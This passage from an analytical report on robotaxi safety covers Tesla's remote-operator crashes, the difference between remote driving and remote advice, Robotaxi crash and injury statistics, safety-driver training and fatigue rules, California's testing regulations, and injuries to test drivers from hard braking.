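A third case followed in Houston in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes an operator who was guiding a car out of a dead-end street when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. This was the first crash report in which Tesla listed the driver as remote.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter for investors, counts five crashes under remote driving in the federal data published by November, so there may be two beyond the three known cases. Because the count comes from an investor's commentary, it needs to be checked against the original reports.

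As with Avride's operators, the failure rate of Tesla's remote operators can't be calculated from these crashes, because Tesla doesn't publish how often they step in. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that didn't.

### Driving from a distance and giving advice

Waymo's remote staff answer queries sent by the car instead of driving it. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, which Electrek quotes, Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving and that its software can reject the staff's advice. In the one exception, specially trained staff can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo said nobody had used this function outside training.

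| | Remote driving | Remote advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the driving task | The remote operator | The software |
| Effect of a slow connection | Steering and braking come late | The car waits longer for an answer |
| View of the scene | Video, with no feel for slopes or kerbs | Video, while the car keeps using its own sensors |
| Known failure | Operator drives into an object | Assistant gives a wrong answer |

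During a delay, the car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the length of the delay. At 45 mph, a half-second delay adds 10 metres, which would be dangerous by itself. At 8 mph it adds 1.8 metres, which a careful operator can allow for, so delay alone probably doesn't explain the crashes into the fence and the barricade. A poor view or a misunderstanding of the scene seems more likely.

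Advice is safer in principle because the software can still brake for a pedestrian after it receives an answer, but people can still give wrong answers. A Waymo assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals, so the car drove past children who were boarding, an error that may be more dangerous than hitting a fence at 8 mph.

Tesla could add some of this protection by having the car block remote commands when its sensors indicate that it would hit something. But operators often take over because the software won't move the car, sometimes for no good reason. They would need a way to override the block, and the car would need a very low speed limit during the override.

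Remote help will matter more as Cybercabs replace ordinary cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened a review of how Tesla certified the Cybercab, notes that the vehicle has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. In August 2026, a Cybercab drove into a large, water-filled pothole at 5 mph, and the monitor aboard had no wheel to steer around it.

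### How safe is Robotaxi?

Tesla's early robotaxi crash rate looked high compared with that of human drivers. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles by November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles, with monitors aboard. He compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes.

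As with Avride, this comparison is unfair because Tesla has to report even minor scrapes. By November 2026 NHTSA's file held 43 Robotaxi reports, and AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* puts the median speed before impact at 1 mph. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), cautioned that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

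Tesla's Robotaxi Safety Report, published on 21 October 2026, argues the opposite. It claims no injuries and no airbag deployments in the 3.11 million driverless miles, over which Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments. If the count and the estimate are right, luck is unlikely to explain the result, because a service as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of no injury crashes. The result for pedestrians and cyclists is uninformative, because Tesla expected only about half a collision, so zero would be the most likely result anyway.

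The count of zero injury crashes may rise, because Tesla published the report three days after the period ended and injuries can take much longer to appear in the records. Claims Journal found that Tesla had updated a July 2025 crash report in December to add minor injuries and a hospital visit. Motorhead says the federal data already include a driverless crash in September 2026 that put someone in hospital. If that is correct and Tesla's benchmark is sound, the 95% upper limit on Robotaxi's injury-crash rate would rise from 33% of the human rate to 52%, which would still be a good result.

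Tesla's driverless Robotaxis have crashed less often per mile as their mileage has grown, so Motorhead's main claim, that Robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage, isn't true of them. By his count, they had nine crashes up to July and 15 in August and September. They had covered roughly 400,000 miles by late July and nearly 2 million by the end of September, so the rate fell from about one crash per 45,000 miles to about one per 100,000.

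The driverless miles also come only from city streets and parking lots, and none of the 43 reported crashes happened on a highway. Tesla's figures leave out both the miles with a monitor and the Cybercab prototypes that test drivers operate elsewhere. One of those prototypes hit a car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway in September 2026, with the system on. Tesla redacted the description of the crash, so the public can't tell who was at fault.

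NHTSA is also reviewing a petition that accuses Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles. None of the alleged incidents involved a collision, so Tesla's injury count would remain zero even if every allegation were true.

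## Rules for test driving and what safety drivers say about the job

The most detailed guidance on choosing, training and supervising safety drivers is voluntary. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published its guide for Level 4 and 5 prototypes in November 2019. SAE then added the guide's content to J3018, its road-testing document, which also covers Level 3, and reclassified the document from an information report to a recommended practice.

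Koopman argues in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) that every company testing on public roads should follow J3018. But he finds J3018 "a bit light" on measuring whether safety drivers reduce risk, because it seems to assume that trained drivers will make testing safe enough. He also wants the emergency button and takeover controls to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-critical electronics, so that they work when the driver needs them.

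### Choosing and training the driver

The consortium recommends hiring people with at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic offence in the past three years. Applicants take a driving test and a drug test, and the company checks their criminal record. Interviewers also look for people who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it, and who expect the car to fail.

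Training then goes through these stages:

1. Trainees drive by hand, first on a closed course, where they practise emergency manoeuvres and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
2. They study the automated system and its sensors in a classroom, then watch the car handle scripted scenes with actors on a closed course.
3. Instructors create faults or situations that the system can't handle, and trainees practise taking over.
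4. Trainees supervise the car on public roads with an experienced colleague, sometimes starting as the co-driver.
5. Qualified drivers return for refresher courses and new tests.

Trainees have to pass written and practical tests before they go out on public roads. The consortium says instructors should never create faults there.

Bainbridge pointed out that operators rarely get to practise taking over. Practising with deliberate faults should help, but Volvo's test-track experiments suggest that experiencing one fault isn't enough. Practising with many kinds of fault may work better, though this is a reasonable guess rather than an experimental result.

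SAE recommends pairing novices with experienced testers and letting crews adjust the software during a drive only after a qualified person has judged the change safe. It also advises developers to check that added equipment doesn't interfere with the car's original systems. Uber had this problem when its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's.

### Hours, phones and debriefs

The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, and more breaks if the route is demanding or the driver has had little rest. It lets each company set its own maximum shift length and says there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. It points to US limits for other jobs, such as 8 or 9 hours of flying for pilots, 11 hours of driving for truck drivers, and 12 hours for train crews.

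The limit on truck drivers' hours is a poor model for safety drivers because steering helps keep a tired person alert, and a safety driver mostly watches.

While the car is driving itself, neither crew member may use a personal phone. The driver may not eat, smoke or wear earbuds, and the crew should talk only about operating the car safely. The consortium wants a monitoring system to record the driver and, depending on the vehicle, to sound an alarm when the driver looks away or seems drowsy. If the system has no alarm, someone should regularly review the recordings. The company should test the monitoring system before relying on it in traffic, so that the crew isn't using one unproven system to supervise another.

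After a trip, the crew reports unplanned takeovers, odd behaviour by the car and anything new, and a separate team reviews the new events. These debriefs can only cover failures that somebody noticed, so they can't replace a review of the recordings. The car also carries instructions in case of a crash, including how to deal with police and firefighters and whom to call at the company.

### Waymo's procedure for tired drivers

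Waymo has published a much more detailed procedure for fatigue. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes twenty countermeasures for preventing, detecting and responding to fatigue. Waymo's safety drivers, whom it calls autonomous specialists, are employed by contractors.

The paper also gives figures from Google's early trial with employees, about which Google had originally published only an anecdote. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point, and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Drivers behaved incautiously in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes.

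Longer sessions naturally give people more time for at least one lapse. If lapses occurred at a constant rate and 11% of 10-minute sessions contained one, the share for 45-minute sessions would be

1 − (1 − 0.11)^4.5 ≈ 41%

The actual figure was 66%, so drivers probably became less careful as a session went on, though the result depends on how long the sessions really were.

Under the framework, a specialist who is about to start or resume supervising fills in an online survey. They rate how sleepy they have felt in the past five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). If they choose 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher, they should consider an extra break and then fill in the survey again. If they are no more alert, a supervisor may step in. Waymo doesn't want employers to use the answers to judge performance, since that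 would give tired people a reason to lie.

During the drive, people and automatic systems monitor the specialist for drowsiness. Notifications and small tasks in the car are meant to keep the specialist engaged. Employers can also change shift rotations, add breaks or move a tired specialist to other work. Someone who is often or severely tired may need retraining, and their employer should reassess them before letting them work alone.

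The survey's main weakness is that it relies on people to notice their own fatigue. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy, so the checks during the drive matter more. The extra tasks are also risky, because people in the 1993 laboratory experiments became complacent when they had other work to do. Tasks that direct attention to the road would be safer than ones that only keep the specialist busy.

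A second specialist doesn't solve the problem either. A colleague in the next seat can't see the driver's face clearly and may be busy with other work. In Waymo's discussions with its specialists, some took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague or were reluctant to report a friend. They also tended to time extra breaks to suit each other and to assume they were fine until their colleague spoke up. These discussions give reasons why a second person could regularly miss fatigue, but they don't measure how often it happens.

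The framework mainly covers involuntary fatigue, so deliberate distraction needs other measures. The Tempe driver, for example, was streaming a television show, which a sleepiness survey wouldn't have prevented.

It's unclear whether Waymo still uses the framework in this form. The company described it as constantly changing and worded much of it as recommendations to the contractors who employ the specialists. Waymo needs some way to manage fatigue, since it still tests cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

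### What California requires by law

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets binding rules for testing. It requires a test driver in the driver's seat unless the company has a driverless permit. The driver must have held a licence for three years, must not have caused an injury crash in that time, and must have no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. The company must train its drivers in defensive driving and in what its system can't do. Before using public roads, it must also test the car in controlled conditions as close as practicable to those on the roads.

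The state's requirements for test drivers omit some of the voluntary measures. They require only one person, in the driver's seat, rather than two, and don't mention cabin cameras. Limits on working hours apply to drivers of heavy trucks but not of ordinary cars. A company must explain how it will prevent fatigue in remote drivers, but the sections on test drivers have no such requirement. A developer could cover these subjects in its safety case, but the developer and the department's reviewers would then decide much of the detail.

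The company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. But the test driver also has a legal duty to obey traffic law while the computer is driving. If the car starts to run a red light, the driver is responsible for stopping it, even if an engineer introduced the fault that morning. This is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone, although police can now issue notices to the manufacturer for a car's traffic violations.

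The rules may not last in their current form. Covington reported in May 2026 that the Teamsters union had vowed to challenge them in court and that some state and federal politicians had promised to overturn them.

China's rules were simpler when Chu and colleagues interviewed safety drivers there in 2022. Every test on a public road needed a human supervisor, whatever the car's level of automation. In Britain, the national standards body, BSI, has a specification for safety operators in road trials. Favaro and colleagues complained that both this specification and J3018 dealt with fatigue only in short mentions of driver monitoring.

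### What a developer must show before removing the driver

To remove the driver in California, a company first needs 50,000 miles of supervised automated driving throughout the area and conditions in which the car will operate. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states. The company then gives the department:

- a safety case with evidence about the software, cybersecurity and operations
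- records of system failures, crashes and hard braking from the previous year
- a plan for monitoring the car and its data link, with a backup communications network
- instructions for police and firefighters, and proof that it has notified local authorities

The mileage requirement proves very little by itself. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would expect 0.94 injury crashes over that distance, and its chance of having none would be

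e^(−0.94) ≈ 39%

The 50,000 miles also include the safety driver's interventions, so even a perfect record could mean the driver was good at catching the car's mistakes. Almost all the proof therefore has to come from the safety case. A developer could, for instance, replay its drivers' takeovers in simulation to estimate what the car would have done alone.

According to Covington, the department can decide for itself when an application is "sufficient", and for commercial service it must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. This may frustrate developers, but a precise limit would be hard to enforce because no developer could drive enough supervised miles to show that it met a limit on deaths. Outside experts can help the department review the evidence, but how much they help depends on who they are and how much of the data they see.

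When a car has no driver on board, staff must still be on call to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and they must be able to immobilise the car. They must also direct the fleet out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the state had proposed permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants, but the final version requires them only for remote drivers. Assistants need a driving licence, and the company must train and certify them for each type of request.

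Assistants can also cause serious mistakes, as when one wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. A permit probably wouldn't have prevented that. Testing assistants regularly on recorded scenes with known answers would be more useful, because it would give the company an error rate.

The California DMV says it can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or weather conditions, as well as suspend it. If a developer of ordinary cars significantly changes how its driverless test fleet operates, it needs another 25,000 supervised miles before it can apply to modify its permit. This requirement encourages developers to expand in stages, but 25,000 miles would reveal only the more common new hazards.

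### What safety drivers in China said

Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022 to find out how the job works in practice. The drivers had done the job for six months to five and a half years. The interviews were online calls of about an hour each, and the researchers sorted the transcripts into common themes.

Most of the drivers had driven for a living before, for example as taxi, truck or gig drivers. Their training lasted from a few weeks to several months, and one said that about half of his group had failed the exams. Some tested with an engineer in the car, and others tested alone.

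Safety drivers learned how the car behaved mainly by being surprised. One driver's company had told him that the radar often missed low objects, but he found it hard to use that information when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He remembered the problem once the car had startled him. Drivers also asked engineers to explain the car's behaviour, but the explanations were usually brief. After the first months, companies did little to check whether drivers' understanding was still correct, even though each update could make it outdated.

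This is a poor way to learn about dangerous faults, because the driver first meets them in traffic and may respond wrongly. Companies could collect these surprises and recreate them on a closed course, giving the next group of trainees some of the same experience at much lower risk.

Drivers had to produce useful takeover data as well as keep the car safe, and their companies had different policies on how long to wait before intervening. Most drivers followed their company's policy in routine situations but ignored it in an emergency and took control. Twenty-one of the 26 said they would rather take over in a risky situation even if the car might be handling it correctly. Taking over is usually sensible with an early prototype, but it could cause a crash if the car is braking for someone the driver hasn't seen.

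Companies commonly judged drivers on their mileage, hours and accidents, and eight drivers said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. A driver whose company wants late takeovers therefore takes a personal risk to improve the company's data. A company that asks drivers to wait before taking over should accept responsibility for accidents caused by waiting.

### Why the drivers said they stayed alert

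Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said supervising needed more attention than driving by hand. Few said their attention faded, and some said they became more focused the longer they drove. These answers seem to contradict the experiments, in which ordinary people became inattentive within half an hour.

Professionals might do better because they worked on busy city streets with cars that still made mistakes, their jobs depended on avoiding accidents, and they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. One driver called the work "very brain-intensive" and said he was very tired at the end of the day.

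But interviews can't measure attention. People don't remember hazards they never noticed, and a driver who feels tense may still look in the wrong place. The researchers also warn that drivers may have been reluctant to admit neglecting their work. Nine of the 26 had already left their jobs, which may have helped them speak freely, but drivers fired for looking at a phone were probably less likely to volunteer.

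The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts and online communities, so the proportions may not apply to all safety drivers. The interviews are much better evidence of what the job demands than of how well people do it. Comparing drivers' accounts with cabin video from the same shifts would show how accurately drivers judge their own attention.

### Injuries from hard braking

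A safety driver can also get hurt when the car doesn't hit anything. In 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch reviewed workplace injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and found at least 24 injuries to test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The injuries included whiplash, sprains and back pain, and many came from sudden braking or swerving.

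Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026), a brief and less reliable account of the same review, attributes 16 of the injuries to Waymo's contractors and up to eight to Zoox.

According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. In at least two other cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described cars stopping suddenly for debris that wasn't there, or when an internal fault shut down the automated system.

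Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of test miles with human operators. Zoox said that it took injuries seriously, that hard braking was sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Hard braking is justified when it keeps the car from hitting a pedestrian, even if it sprains the driver's back, but not when the car brakes for debris that isn't there. SlashGear reported that current Zoox drivers told TechCrunch the test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

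To judge whether these injuries are rare, we would need to know how many miles test drivers covered or how many hours they worked in 2024 and 2025. Suppose Waymo's contractors had 16 injuries while supervising 20 million miles at an average of 20 mph. They would have worked a million hours, with one injury for every 31 years of full-time work. If they supervised only 5 million miles at the same speed, there would be one injury for every 8 years, which would be a serious problem in almost any job.

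Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies expanded and drove more test miles, so the rise doesn't show that the cars became rougher. Some of the Waymo injuries happened at service depots rather than on the road. The records leave out injuries that drivers didn't report, and they don't always show whether the car was right to brake.

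Crash statistics miss most of this harm, because a car can hurt its driver by braking for no reason without hitting anything. California's new reports on hard braking should include some of these events, though not those on slower streets. Companies could help by publishing injuries per hour worked and reporting necessary stops separately from false alarms.

### Evidence, judgement and custom

Some of the usual safeguards are supported by experiments or simple physics, some by the judgement of experienced people, and some mainly by practice in other industries.

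| Measure | Typical practice | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Two people in early testing | Judgement |
| Shift limits | 15-minute break every 2 hours | Custom for the numbers, evidence for shorter stints |
| Cabin cameras | Alarms or reviewed recordings | Evidence for watching the road, judgement for readiness to act |
| Staged routes | Closed course, then easy roads, then hard ones | Physics for lower speeds, judgement for the rest |

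A **second operator** lets the driver concentrate on the road, and laboratory work supports giving the person who monitors a machine no other task. Nobody has measured how many more failures a crew of two catches. The consortium recommends two people for early testing, and Waymo's framework lets qualified specialists work alone with certain software versions. Uber removed its second operator when testing seemed to be going well. Using two people early and one later is the usual practice, but it is questionable because the second person's help matters more once failures become rare. Before removing the second operator, a developer should have to show that a lone driver remains attentive, rather than infer it from the car's good record.

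**Shift limits** are well supported in principle, but the two-hour figure doesn't come from research on safety drivers. The experiments and Google's early trial suggest that attention can fade within half an hour, at least among people who don't supervise cars for a living. One-hour stints, like those of the Chinese drivers, look like a better starting point. Developers could easily test this by comparing missed glances and late takeovers in the first and second hours of ordinary shifts.

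**Cabin cameras** are the easiest measure to defend. Gaze warnings reduce long glances away from the road, and recordings let a supervisor find a driver who uses a phone. Cameras don't show whether a driver who is looking ahead understands that the car won't brake. That is a reason to combine them with other measures, but it's still hard to see why California's requirements for test drivers leave them out.

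**Staged routes** help most when the early stages are slow. If a pedestrian appears 40 metres ahead, a driver has about 2.8 seconds to start braking at 25 mph, but only half a second at 45 mph. That advantage doesn't depend on the driver's character or training. The order of the other stages is more a matter of judgement, because an easy route may also be so dull that the driver stops paying attention. Good results on quiet streets are also weak evidence about freeways or roadworks, so each new stage should begin with more supervision than the last one had at its end.
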